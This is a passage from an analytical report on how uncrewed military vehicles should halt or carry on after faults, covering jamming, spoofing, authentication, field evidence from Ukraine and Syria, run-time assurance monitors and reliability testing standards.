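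A boat holding position is also an obstacle. The GARC could have hit the Corsair in July just as easily if the Corsair had been holding still. Position-holding also endangers recovery crews, because the engine may start without warning to correct the boat's drift while someone is attaching a tow line. The crew therefore needs to be able to switch off position-holding before approaching, and to see that it is off.

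### Warning nearby vehicles

A halted vehicle can warn others with lights, a horn or a radio message that gives its position. The warning equipment needs its own battery, since a power failure may have caused the halt. These warnings matter most for small boats at night. The GARC is only 16 feet (5 metres) long, so the crew of a large ship may not see an unlit one in time to avoid it.

Warnings reduce the harm from a halt, so a vehicle with good warning equipment can stop on weaker evidence. If a warning cuts *S* in the shipping lane from 20 to 10, the threshold for stopping falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

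This benefit depends on whether the others can react. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers 2.3 kilometres in five minutes and may need much of that distance to turn or stop. Another drone has to receive the warning, interpret it correctly and change course, which may be difficult when the two boats come from different manufacturers, as they did in July. Reuters' unnamed source blamed that collision and the June accident partly on poor communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software, so a boat might receive a warning but fail to act on it. Until vehicles can reliably exchange warnings, trial supervisors need a way to pause every vehicle near the halted one.

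### Choosing the response by place and mission phase

Designers can also program different fallback actions for different places. A boat might stop immediately on a test range but slow down and leave when it is in a shipping lane. The boat then needs a reliable position and an up-to-date map, and an enemy who can falsify the position may be able to choose which action the boat takes.

If the boat cannot determine its position, slowing down may be the safest compromise. In the earlier example, with a 10 per cent probability that the boat is out of control, slowing down causes an average harm of 6 in the shipping lane and perhaps 2.5 on the empty range, where a slow boat obstructs almost nobody. If the boat is equally likely to be in either place, the average is about 4, compared with 10 for carrying on and 10.5 for stopping.

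The right response to a fault can also change during a mission. gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026) reports that a Corsair picked up two US Army aviators after their helicopter crashed off Oman in June 2026. The boat carried them to another place on the water, where a helicopter lifted them off. If a fault had occurred while the men were climbing aboard, idling would have kept the boat from running into them. Once they were on board, idling would have left them adrift, and continuing slowly towards the helicopter might have been better.

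On 12 July, three Corsairs struck a maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base in a one-way attack. If a boat stalled among friendly ships on its way to such an attack, the crew could not safely tow it in as they did the boats in May, because they would be working beside a live weapon. A boat that stops near its launch point therefore also needs a way to make its weapon safe.

The Navy has also kept using the types of boat and software involved in the California trials. In July 2026, it used a GARC in a live-fire exercise off Hawaii that sank the former USS Peleliu, and Sandboxx (2026) reports that Lattice was running on the boats. The exercise shows that the Navy still trusts this combination enough to use it, but a planned sinking is a poor test of how a boat should halt among other traffic.

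The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* (2026) describes a more relevant trial near Long Beach, California, which lasted about three and a half hours and used a 368-ton support vessel running Lattice and HD Hyundai's navigation software. The companies say that the trial included emergency responses to system failures, but do not specify whether the vessel stopped, slowed down or moved out of the way. The choice matters more for a vessel of this size, because a ship that hits it could suffer far more damage than one that hits a 16-foot boat.

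Choosing a response by mission phase adds another possible error, because someone has to tell the vehicle when the phase changes. A rescue boat still set to "pickup" after leaving with its passengers would idle at the wrong time if a fault occurred. The boat can guard against this by comparing the setting with its speed and position. If it is travelling at 15 knots while set to "pickup", it can alert the operator before a fault occurs.

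## What if the enemy can cause the stop?

The rule for stopping or carrying on was based on false alarms that happen by chance. But an enemy who knows that a vehicle halts when it loses contact with its operator can cause the halt on purpose, where it does the most harm. A supply truck working as designed may then stop on a road that enemy drones are watching. A vehicle that returns to base instead avoids this danger, but an enemy may be able to send it to the wrong place.

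### Jamming, spoofing and forged commands

Whether an enemy can jam a control link depends on power and distance. Suppose the jammer is 100 times as powerful as the operator's radio and is 20 kilometres from the vehicle. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the jammer's signal is stronger if the operator is more than 20 / √100 = 2 kilometres from the vehicle. Close to the ground, signals often weaken with roughly the fourth power of the distance, and the operator's signal stays stronger out to about 6.3 kilometres.

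This may help explain why *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes ground robots as harder to jam than aerial drones. But the same weakening also shortens the operator's range, and it affects a jammer on an aircraft overhead much less.

The enemy can also jam the operator's receiver instead of the vehicle's. The vehicle still receives heartbeats, so its watchdog timer does not run out, but the operator loses the camera picture and has to stop the vehicle or drive it blind.

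Spoofing uses false signals to mislead vehicles that navigate by satellite. If the signals place a returning drone 3 kilometres east of its true position, it will end up 3 kilometres west of its base. An enemy could jam the control link to start the return, then use spoofing to choose where the drone ends up. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that spoofing has interfered with the missions of US border-protection drones near Mexico. It also warns that slow spoofing is hard to detect because it resembles the natural drift of a GPS position. If a monitor ignores errors that grow by less than half a metre per second, an enemy who adds 0.4 metres per second can move the vehicle 720 metres off course in half an hour.

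A forged stop command needs less transmitting power than jamming, since one accepted message is enough. If every vehicle in a fleet obeys the same stop code, that message could halt them all. The enemy may not even need to understand the code, because replaying a recording of a genuine stop command could work. Forged stops are a danger to design against, though confirmed combat cases are hard to find in public sources.

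### What the defences cost

Authentication protects against forged commands. The operator's unit and the vehicle share a secret key, which the unit uses to calculate a short code from each message. The vehicle repeats the calculation and ignores the message if the codes differ. If the calculation includes a message number, like the ones used to detect late heartbeats, the vehicle can also reject old messages that the enemy has recorded and replayed.

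An enemy sending 100 random guesses a second would find a valid 16-bit code in about 11 minutes on average, but finding a 64-bit code would take billions of years. Sending 64 extra bits takes less than 7 milliseconds, even on a slow radio link of 9,600 bits per second.

Managing the keys is harder. A vehicle with the wrong key rejects genuine stop commands, and an allied soldier without the right key cannot stop a vehicle by radio. If each vehicle has its own key, the enemy gains less by capturing one vehicle, but a fleet-wide stop needs a separate code for each vehicle. The stop button on the vehicle's body can work without a key, since an enemy close enough to press it could also disable the vehicle by hand.

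Authentication does not prevent jamming, so an enemy who cannot forge a stop command can still cause a stop by blocking the heartbeats. Frequency hopping, which *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) lists among the defences, makes this harder by switching the link rapidly between frequencies. But both radios have to switch at the same time, and a vehicle that falls out of sync needs time to reconnect.

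With several links, the operator has other ways to reach the vehicle if one fails. Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that Ukrainian units alternate between radio, the Starlink satellite service, fibre-optic cables and airborne relays. A vehicle that tries three links in turn, waiting half a second for each, takes 1.5 seconds to find that all three have failed. At 15 kilometres per hour, it travels about 6 metres in that time. Listening to all three at once shortens the delay but requires more equipment and a rule for what to do when their commands differ.

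Links that look separate can also share a weakness. A Ukrainian who navigates robots told CEPA, a US think tank, that a Starlink terminal needs GPS to locate itself and connect to satellites. Heavy GPS jamming could therefore cut both the control link and the vehicle's navigation. A fibre-optic cable avoids radio jamming, but it limits how far the vehicle can travel and can snag or break.

A vehicle can estimate its position without satellites by tracking its own movements. The developer of the Sirko-S1, a 45-kilogram Ukrainian robot, claims that it can drive back to where it last had a signal without using GPS or a compass. According to Focus' *Наземный дрон Sirko-S1 получил "революционную функцию"*, the robot uses wheel sensors to record its path on the way out. Mud makes this less accurate because the wheels slip, and a heading error of one degree puts the robot 35 metres off course after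 2 kilometres. That accuracy may be enough to regain a signal but not to stay on a narrow track between mines.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is a remote-controlled Russian ground vehicle with a 30 mm cannon. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* reports results that A.P. Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, presented at a conference in April 2018. During trials in Syria, operators lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among low-rise buildings, they could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away, though its intended range was about 2,800 metres, according to Task & Purpose.

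Other outlets repeat these figures, but they rely on the same presentation, so they are not independent confirmation. SOFREP, a military news site, questioned whether the Uran-9 had fought in Syria, partly because Russia had released no convincing pictures of it there. The figures are still fairly credible, because a defence ministry researcher had little reason to invent failures in a Russian weapon.

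They do not show that jamming caused the failures. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* attributes them to hills, buildings and other terrain, and treats jamming as an additional risk. Task & Purpose also notes that "loss of control" is unclear. It could mean that the vehicle halted each time or that it kept moving, and the danger to people nearby would depend greatly on which. Either way, an enemy would need little or no jamming to break a link that already fails behind ordinary houses.

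### Ukraine's ground robots

Much more recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where ground robots mainly carry supplies and evacuate wounded soldiers, and operators still make most of the important decisions. NDTV's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Carry Out 24,500 Missions This Year* (2026) reports just over 2,900 missions for November 2025. The monthly total rose to 7,511 in January 2026 and a record 31,398 in October, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Units earn points towards new equipment for each successful mission they log, so these figures may leave out many failures and cannot be used to calculate a loss rate.

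Reports of losses come mostly from individual units. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one to operator error and one to a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small explosive drone that a pilot steers by video. A platoon commander quoted in UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* reported three or four robots destroyed in a week. Bidochko cites a manufacturer who said one brigade was losing two to five a day. Another officer, quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said that in some conditions Russian drones and rough terrain kept robots from reaching their destination four times out of five.

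These numbers may all be accurate, since some units run far more missions than others and over more dangerous ground. Only the 92nd Brigade's figure includes both losses and missions, giving a loss rate of about 3 per cent per mission.

Jorge Rivero, a former US Marine bomb-disposal technician writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, reports that Russian drones destroy most of the Ukrainian robots that are lost. Bidochko also lists mines, small-arms fire, broken communications and difficult terrain as causes. But a single loss can have two causes. If a robot halts because it has lost its link and a drone hits it ten minutes later, the unit will probably record a drone strike. Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that its drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between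 January and 23 November, but that count also doesn't show how many had already stopped.

When a Ukrainian robot loses its link, it either halts or enters an uncontrolled state, and both leave it vulnerable, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*. Bidochko adds that losing only the video can strand a robot in a crater or on an exposed road.

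The navigator who spoke to CEPA described guiding a robot carrying a casualty across 1.7 kilometres of hostile ground. He said the journey took two and a half hours because the Starlink connection dropped every five metres. Taken literally, this means about 340 interruptions, or one every 26 seconds. He thought 95 out of 100 such missions would fail. Some emergency stops require someone to reset the vehicle by hand after every lost link, which would have stranded this robot after the first few metres.

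Starlink itself has since become a target. Bidochko reports that Russia has used dedicated systems to jam its satellite frequencies since mid-2026. Losing access to the service has a similar effect. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink* reports that Russian troops cut off from Starlink had to control their ground robots from handheld consoles nearby, which put the operators back within reach of the enemy.

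### Does jamming make onboard autonomy necessary?

The argument for autonomy is that a robot on a long journey may lose its link several times. Ukrainian supply routes now reach 15 to 20 kilometres, and robots typically travel at up to 15 kilometres per hour, so a 20-kilometre trip takes at least 80 minutes. If the link fails at random once every ten minutes on average, the chance of completing an 80-minute trip without an interruption is e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. A robot that halts each time the link fails will spend much of its journey as a stationary target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US think tank, argues that drones capable of adaptive decisions could work without communicating with an operator, though it says they take more time and money to develop.

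In October 2026, Ukraine's Lava regiment tested a robot with more limited autonomy on a combat supply route. According to *93% of route without operator*, an article on the news site Censor.NET, the robot drove itself for 93 per cent of a 20-kilometre route, and an operator drove the remaining 1.4 kilometres. UNIAN's claim that it travelled nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention is therefore overstated. Another robot had already scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. The regiment says the system depends less on a continuous link, but does not mention any loss of contact during the trip. The trip is better evidence that autonomy reduces an operator's work than that it defeats jamming.

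Better links might solve much of the problem sooner. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian technology executive, told Small Wars Journal that attaching fibre-optic cables to ground robots may be enough to deal with the immediate difficulties. The laser-scanned map also requires a second robot to travel the dangerous route first, and a new crater can make the map out of date.

A more serious objection is that a vehicle that keeps moving after losing contact cannot be recalled. Suppose a robot carrying ammunition to a friendly position loses its link 5 kilometres away, and the enemy captures the position ten minutes later. At 15 kilometres per hour, the robot will deliver its ammunition to the enemy ten minutes after that. If it had halted, its operator might still have lost it, but might instead have regained the link and ordered it back.

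Designers can limit how far a vehicle continues without contact. They might require it to make contact at points 2 kilometres apart and turn back if it cannot. At full speed, it would then be beyond recall for no more than about eight minutes at a time on the way out. These points should be under cover and vary between trips, or the enemy may wait there. An armed vehicle can also keep moving with its weapon locked. With such limits, there is a fairly strong case for letting an unarmed supply robot carry on along a known route. The case is much weaker for an attack drone, because the purpose of its journey is to deliver an explosive, which may end up somewhere nobody intended.

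### A Ukrainian drone over Estonia

On 19 May 2026, a Ukrainian military drone entered south-eastern Estonia from Russia around noon. A Romanian fighter jet on a NATO training flight shot it down with a single missile at 12:14 p.m. Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026) reports that, according to the Estonian military, the incident happened amid heavy Russian jamming and GPS spoofing. Ukraine apologised and blamed Russian electronic warfare.

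It is less certain that interference caused this drone to stray. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, later listed mistakes in setting drone routes as another possible cause of the incursions, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). He said 39 drones had entered Estonian airspace on 12 days and six had fallen on Estonian territory. Ukraine used thousands of drones against targets in nearby parts of Russia during this period, so at most about 2 per cent strayed into Estonia.

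Whether Russia steers the drones there deliberately is also disputed. A Ukrainian spokesman quoted in Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* says it does. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) describes this as unclear, because jamming that protects Russian ports could also send the drones there by accident.

The distances make an accident plausible. Some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory. Over that distance, a heading error of three degrees puts a drone 52 kilometres off course if jamming stops it from correcting. On 25 March, a drone hit a chimney at the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. The head of Estonia's armed forces said the drone was almost certainly carrying explosives.

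A boundary that triggers flight termination may not keep such a drone out of a neighbouring country, because spoofing can give it a false position. A time limit does not depend on satellite navigation, so it could still end the flight, but the drone might be over a town when the time runs out.

### Capture and the danger of approaching

A vehicle that halts near the enemy may be captured along with its recordings, route plans and radio keys. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), a survey of drone defences, lists self-destruction as a last resort when a drone cannot regain its link. But if losing the link is enough to trigger self-destruction, an enemy can destroy the vehicle by jamming it. A timer set to one hour would also have destroyed at least one Uran-9 during the trials in Syria, where the longest loss of control lasted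 an hour and a half.

If the alarm is false, erasing data does less damage. A vehicle that encrypts its data can make everything unreadable by deleting a short decryption key. It could delete the key to its old recordings soon after losing contact, since it does not need them to get home. It should keep its radio keys longer, because without them it cannot recognise its operator. It might erase those only when a sensor detects that someone has opened its casing. A friendly mechanic would trigger the same sensor, so the recovery crew needs a way to identify itself before opening it.

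Destroying the vehicle makes sense only when its capture would do serious harm and nobody friendly is likely to be nearby. It is never acceptable on a robot carrying a casualty. Bidochko describes a robot that evacuated a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk in March 2026. An FPV drone hit the robot, which briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. A short self-destruct timer triggered by the loss of contact could have killed him.

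An explosive charge also threatens anyone who comes to recover the vehicle, especially if its timer is still running. The crew needs a way to disarm the charge from a distance and confirm that it is disarmed. If the link is still down, a short-range radio or a cable might work, but both bring someone closer to the charge. It may be safest to stay away from the vehicle until the timer runs out, but even then the charge may have failed to explode and still be live.

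Enemy drones may also be watching the halted vehicle and waiting for a crew to arrive. UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian troops evacuated a damaged ground robot using another ROV* describes how a larger robot carried the damaged one away. A soldier still had to enter the danger zone to load it, while electronic warfare and interceptor drones provided cover. Both returned safely. Jamming may protect the soldier from enemy drones, but it can also cut the recovery robot's link.

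Sometimes a person has to approach because the robot's task cannot wait. Rivero operated a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. Its link often failed behind buildings and in ditches, and the team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

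## How can anyone know that the stop will work?

A stop can pass every trial and still fail when someone needs it. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the stop simple enough to check thoroughly and by testing it many times. Both are easier if the stop is separate from the software that drives the vehicle, because that software is usually far more complex and changes more often.

### Why the stop should not depend on the driving software

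A frozen program cannot carry out a command to stop. A program can also fail while it is still running. If a truck's camera software mistakes a crouching soldier for a bush, an automatic stop that uses the same software to look for people will make the same mistake, and the truck will drive on without detecting any fault.

Such mistakes are especially hard to rule out in a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote. A testing guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) says that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Their outputs can be unpredictable, a small change in the input can alter them, and some models are too complex and opaque to follow. Even a rough search of the possible situations takes too long. Twelve conditions, such as light, rain and slope, with five settings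 each, produce 5¹² or about 244 million combinations. At one test a minute, trying them all would take 464 years.

Running the same model on two computers protects against a broken computer, but not against a mistake in the model, because both copies will make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on safety monitors for autonomous systems, therefore recommends backups that use different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. A radar that measures only distance might detect a soldier that the camera software mistook for a bush.

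The relays and current loop of a ground vehicle's emergency stop contain no learned model, so they avoid this problem. But if no person is watching, an automatic system still has to determine when to trigger the stop.

### Run-time assurance, step by step

Run-time assurance leaves that decision to a simple, verified monitor, which checks a complex controller's commands and replaces any that would break a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the US Air Force's research laboratory, explains how it works.

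An untrusted controller, such as a learned model, proposes a command. A monitor reads the vehicle's position and speed and predicts where the command could take it. The monitor then compares the prediction with a safety limit that engineers set beforehand, such as a minimum distance from a cliff. If the vehicle could still stay within the limit, a switch passes the command unchanged to the steering, throttle and brakes. Otherwise, the switch connects a backup controller, which may simply brake in a straight line.

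The monitor needs no information about how the untrusted controller reached its command, so that controller can be a learned model or a person. Engineers can also retrain a learned model without verifying the monitor again, and a larger model does not make the monitor harder to verify.

Engineers call the version with a switch and a backup controller the Simplex architecture. *S3A* (2012), a paper on protecting such systems from intruders, describes a design that puts the monitor and backup controller on a separate chip, so that a crash of the main processor doesn't disable them. The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, according to *Certified Control* (2021). The plane has a complex main flight controller and a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

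Some monitors change an unsafe command as little as possible instead of switching controllers. If the driving software commands 12 metres per second and the highest safe speed is 9, the monitor lowers the command to 9. This causes fewer spurious stops, but there is more to verify because the monitor has to calculate a safe command as well as detect an unsafe one.

### An example: braking before a quarry

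The monitor has to act before the vehicle reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no command can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set from which the vehicle can still avoid breaking one. The monitor has to keep the vehicle in the smaller set.

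Suppose a truck is driving towards the edge of a quarry, which is marked on its map. Its speed *v* is 10 metres per second, and it can accelerate at *a* = 2 metres per second squared. The monitor checks the truck every *T* = 0.1 seconds. When the monitor intervenes, the throttle closes at once, the brakes take *t* = 0.2 seconds to act, and the truck then slows at *b* = 5 metres per second squared.

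If the monitor approves a command, it cannot intervene until the next check. It has to assume that the driving software will accelerate as hard as possible until then, which would bring the truck to a speed of *v* + *aT* = 10.2 metres per second. The monitor can approve the command only if the distance to the edge is at least

*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*) × *t* + (*v* + *aT*)² / (2*b*).

The first two terms add up to the distance the truck covers before the next check, about 1 metre. The third is the 2 metres it covers while the brakes engage, and the last is the 10.4 metres it needs to brake. The total is about 13.5 metres.

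If the edge is 14 metres away, the monitor approves the command. If the truck then accelerates as hard as it can, the edge will be 13 metres away at the next check, and the monitor will stop the truck about half a metre from the edge. A monitor that intervened only when the edge was less than 12 metres away, the stopping distance at the original speed, could let the truck fall in.

Moving hazards need a wider margin. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a study of autonomous road vehicles, describes a monitor that calculates every position the vehicle and other vehicles could reach in the next moments. If the vehicle's possible positions overlap with another's, the monitor switches to the safety controller. In the quarry example, the truck could take about 2.3 seconds to stop after a check. A soldier running at 3 metres per second can cover about 7 metres in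 that time, so the monitor would have to assume he could be anywhere within 7 metres of his current position. A truck working among soldiers would stop often unless it drove slowly.

### What the monitor cannot catch

The calculation for the truck is reliable only if its numbers are accurate. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee no longer holds when the real vehicle differs significantly from the model engineers used to derive the guarantee. If mud limits the truck's braking to 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor intervenes 13.5 metres from the edge, the truck will go over at about 7 metres per second. Engineers could prevent this by assuming mud everywhere, but the monitor would then intervene 29 metres from the edge even on dry ground.

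A hazard that the monitor's sensors miss is a more serious problem. Unlike the quarry, a fresh crater would not be on the map. If the sensors miss it too, the monitor will approve a command to drive into it, even though every part of the system is working as designed. The same is true if spoofing gives the monitor a false position. Giving the monitor its own sensors helps, and *Synergistic Simplex* extends the method from checking commands to checking what the vehicle perceives. But a monitor that misses fewer hazards may also stop the vehicle more often for harmless objects.

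The monitor also cannot help if the backup controller has no safe action. When a person steps out 5 metres in front of the truck, the truck will hit him even if the monitor detects him immediately. For this reason, Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. The truck still needs driving software that slows down near places where people might step out.

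### What flights and case studies have shown

The clearest success in real flying is Auto GCAS, the system that pulls a fighter up before it hits the ground. Hobbs and colleagues treat it as run-time assurance with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. In May 2016, Auto GCAS recovered an F-16 less than 3,000 feet above the Arizona desert, after the student pilot lost consciousness and the aircraft dropped more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds.

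This was a real emergency, so it is good evidence that the method can work outside a laboratory, but one recovery is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a case study of collision avoidance in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, a common kind of learned model. The networks occasionally produced unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented every collision, and the researchers proved that it would. Engineers do not have to verify the backup controller in advance, because the system checks during operation that a safe backup plan exists before it accepts a new command. The proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move, so flight tests would be needed to show how well it holds in turbulence or with a faulty sensor.

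The F-16 recovery therefore shows a monitor working in a real aircraft with a human pilot, while the case study shows one restraining learned controllers in modelled aircraft. Neither is strong evidence that a monitor would work on a truck that relies on learned software to find its way across a battlefield.

### How MIL-STD-882 grades software

Engineers usually rate the risk from hardware by how severe an accident would be and how likely it is. The likelihood of a software failure is harder to estimate because programs do not wear out. A bug may stay hidden for years and then cause a failure every time a particular situation arises. Under the US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers therefore grade software by how severe an accident would be and how much control the software has over the hardware. The grade also depends on whether anything independent of the software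 can intervene.

It has five control categories for software. In the highest, the software controls dangerous hardware, and neither a person nor a device can detect a problem and intervene in time. In the second, either an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene or an operator has to act immediately on what the software displays. In the third, the software's commands take effect only if a person or another device completes them, and there are further independent safeguards. The two lowest cover software that only supplies safety-related information and software with no effect on safety.

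Severity has four levels, and the highest includes any accident that could cause a death or a loss of at least $10 million. According to LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, the control category and the severity together give a criticality index, which sets the minimum analysis and testing for the software.

Having an operator does not automatically put a truck's driving software in a lower category. The operator in the earlier example needed 47 metres to stop a truck moving at 10 metres per second. If the software steers towards a ditch 30 metres away, she cannot stop the truck in time, even though she has the authority to intervene. An independent monitor might be able to, but its own software then needs very thorough checking because there is no further backup if it fails.

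The current edition is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. The Pentagon amended it on 27 September 2023, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still listed the amended version as active and most current in June 2026. Slides from a 2024 conference of NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe a working group that would recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it in favour of a civilian one, or replace parts of it.

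According to AcqNotes, a reference site on Pentagon purchasing, the standard requires engineers to assess hazards from autonomy, AI and unmanned systems. If a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, the contractor is bound only by its definitions and general requirements, which include the rules for grading software.

### How many trials prove 99.9 per cent?

Grading tells engineers how much testing to do, but not how reliable the stop is. Suppose an army wants to show by trials alone that a stop works at least 99.9 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. If the true reliability were only 99.9 per cent, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. The army needs enough trials to make such a lucky run unlikely, with a probability of no more than 5 per cent:

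0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2.

It therefore needs 2,995 trials without a single failure. Each extra nine in the target makes the task about ten times longer.

| Reliability to demonstrate | Failure-free trials for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 29 |
| 99 per cent | 299 |
| 99.9 per cent | 2,995 |
| 99.99 per cent | 29,956 |

At ten trials a day, 2,995 trials take 300 days. If one stop fails, the required total rises to 4,742. Even a stop with a true reliability of 99.99 per cent has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. A demonstration of 20 stops without a failure shows only that the reliability is at least 86 per cent.

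The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand stops on dry asphalt provide little evidence about stopping in mud, and repeated stops with one vehicle may never reveal a defect that affects one vehicle in 50. If engineers change the stop's software halfway through, the earlier trials may no longer count. Keeping the stop separate from the driving software helps here too, because its trial results can remain valid when only the driving software changes.

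### How test ranges approve flight termination

Flight termination systems cannot be put through thousands of full trials, because each trial could destroy an aircraft. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) nevertheless requires the same figure at US test ranges, a minimum reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence.

Engineers predict this reliability by calculation and do not have to demonstrate it with 2,995 flights. The ranges consider the requirement met if the system complies with the standard's design rules, its components pass their tests, and the whole system passes checks before flight. An older US rule for rocket launches, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), used the same figure and required engineers to base the prediction on the reliability of each component, including the effects of storage, transport and maintenance.

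Testing components is cheaper than testing aircraft, but it does not remove the statistical problem. If a system needs all five of its components to work, each must be 99.98 per cent reliable for the system to be 99.9 per cent reliable. Proving that by counting successes would take nearly 15,000 trials per component. A relay that switches every five seconds could complete them in 21 hours, but testing one relay 15,000 times would reveal little about how relays differ from one another.

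The Range Commanders Council therefore relies heavily on tests that are harsher than normal use. To qualify a type of electronic component for a single flight, engineers put it through at least 24 temperature cycles between −34°C and 71°C, or over a wider range if the flight will be more extreme. They also test it for vibration and shock. If a component survives conditions well beyond those it should meet in flight, engineers have good reason to trust it, although the tests do not produce a failure rate. The evidence applies only to the component as tested, so the component has to qualify again if the manufacturer moves production or stops it for more than three years.

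Redundancy reduces the number of trials much more. Suppose a system has two identical channels, and either can end the flight. If each works 97 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.03² = 0.0009, so the system works 99.91 per cent of the time. Showing that one channel is 97 per cent reliable takes 99 failure-free trials, while testing the whole system directly would take 2,995.

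But this works only if the channels are independent. If a fault common to both channels, such as a software bug, disables the system once in every 500 uses, the system's reliability falls to about 99.7 per cent. The 99 trials would have an 82 per cent chance of missing that fault. To reduce shared failures, the standard requires separate power sources, cables and connectors, and calls for the channels to be as far apart as possible. It also requires that a failure elsewhere in the vehicle not disable flight termination. However, it allows the channels to share passive parts such as an antenna, so some common weaknesses can remain.

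The software rules are just as strict. By default, no section of the program may have more than 200 lines of executable code, tests must follow every path through it, and an independent team must verify the result. Engineers can do this for a program that compares a position with a boundary, but not in any useful way for a learned model, whose behaviour depends on perhaps millions of numbers that no one chose individually. This is a strong practical reason to keep learned models out of the stop.

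### The observers at Fort Hood

Until engineers have gathered enough evidence that an automatic stop works, people often have to stand in for it. In the summer of 2022, the Army tested robotic combat vehicles at Fort Hood, Texas. Soldiers drove them over varied ground, tested how well they avoided obstacles and fired their weapons on the move. A safety observer followed every vehicle in case of an incident, according to Military Times. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Orlowski, who managed the Army office responsible for the vehicles, said the service needed to "move away from that", especially if it wanted to field vehicles that were provably safe.

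An observer who follows each vehicle cancels much of the benefit of having nobody on board, and in combat would face the danger that the vehicle was meant to spare soldiers. Observers can also make test results look better than they are. If an observer stops a truck five metres before its automatic stop was due to act, nobody learns whether it would have worked. Counting that run as a success hides a possible failure, while counting it as a failure may understate the vehicle's reliability. The test team can record when each intervention happened and then repeat the situation with a dummy in place of a person.

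More recent practice suggests a gradual move away from human observers. Independent controllers such as Moog's can take over part of the observer's job by watching for nearby people and forbidden areas. But the self-driving cars and vans at Fort Benning still have a safety driver on board during testing, four years after Fort Hood. An army could phase observers out by first moving them from beside the vehicle to a remote screen, then having each one watch several vehicles. Each step should depend on how often the observers have had to intervene. If they have not intervened in 299 independent missions, the army can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one mission in 100 needs them. That may be enough for slow supply runs on a closed range, but probably not for armed vehicles among troops.

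### Changes written by AI

All this evidence can become out of date when someone changes the software, and AI tools now make changes quickly. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Pentagon), took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and remain fully accountable for it. Before they add it to a program, someone must examine it for safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs.

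The instruction does not cover software that the Pentagon funds as research, advanced technology or prototypes until it enters acquisition or operational use. This exemption probably includes much of the software on DARPA's experimental vehicles. Soldiers may therefore work beside a prototype whose AI-written braking code the instruction did not require anyone to review, although a test range may have its own rules. Reviewing the code later could also be harder, because years of changes may have built up.

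The basic requirement for human approval also does not require a reviewer other than the developer who used the AI tool. A developer who misunderstands how the brakes work may approve code that reflects the same misunderstanding. The test ranges' demand for an independent team is a better safeguard.

Retraining a learned model can change how a vehicle drives without changing any code, so a reviewer may have nothing to read. For AI in the vehicle itself, the instruction instead requires measurable performance benchmarks, checks before deployment and continuous monitoring in use. These can show that a model has become worse on average, but a rare, dangerous mistake may not change the average noticeably.

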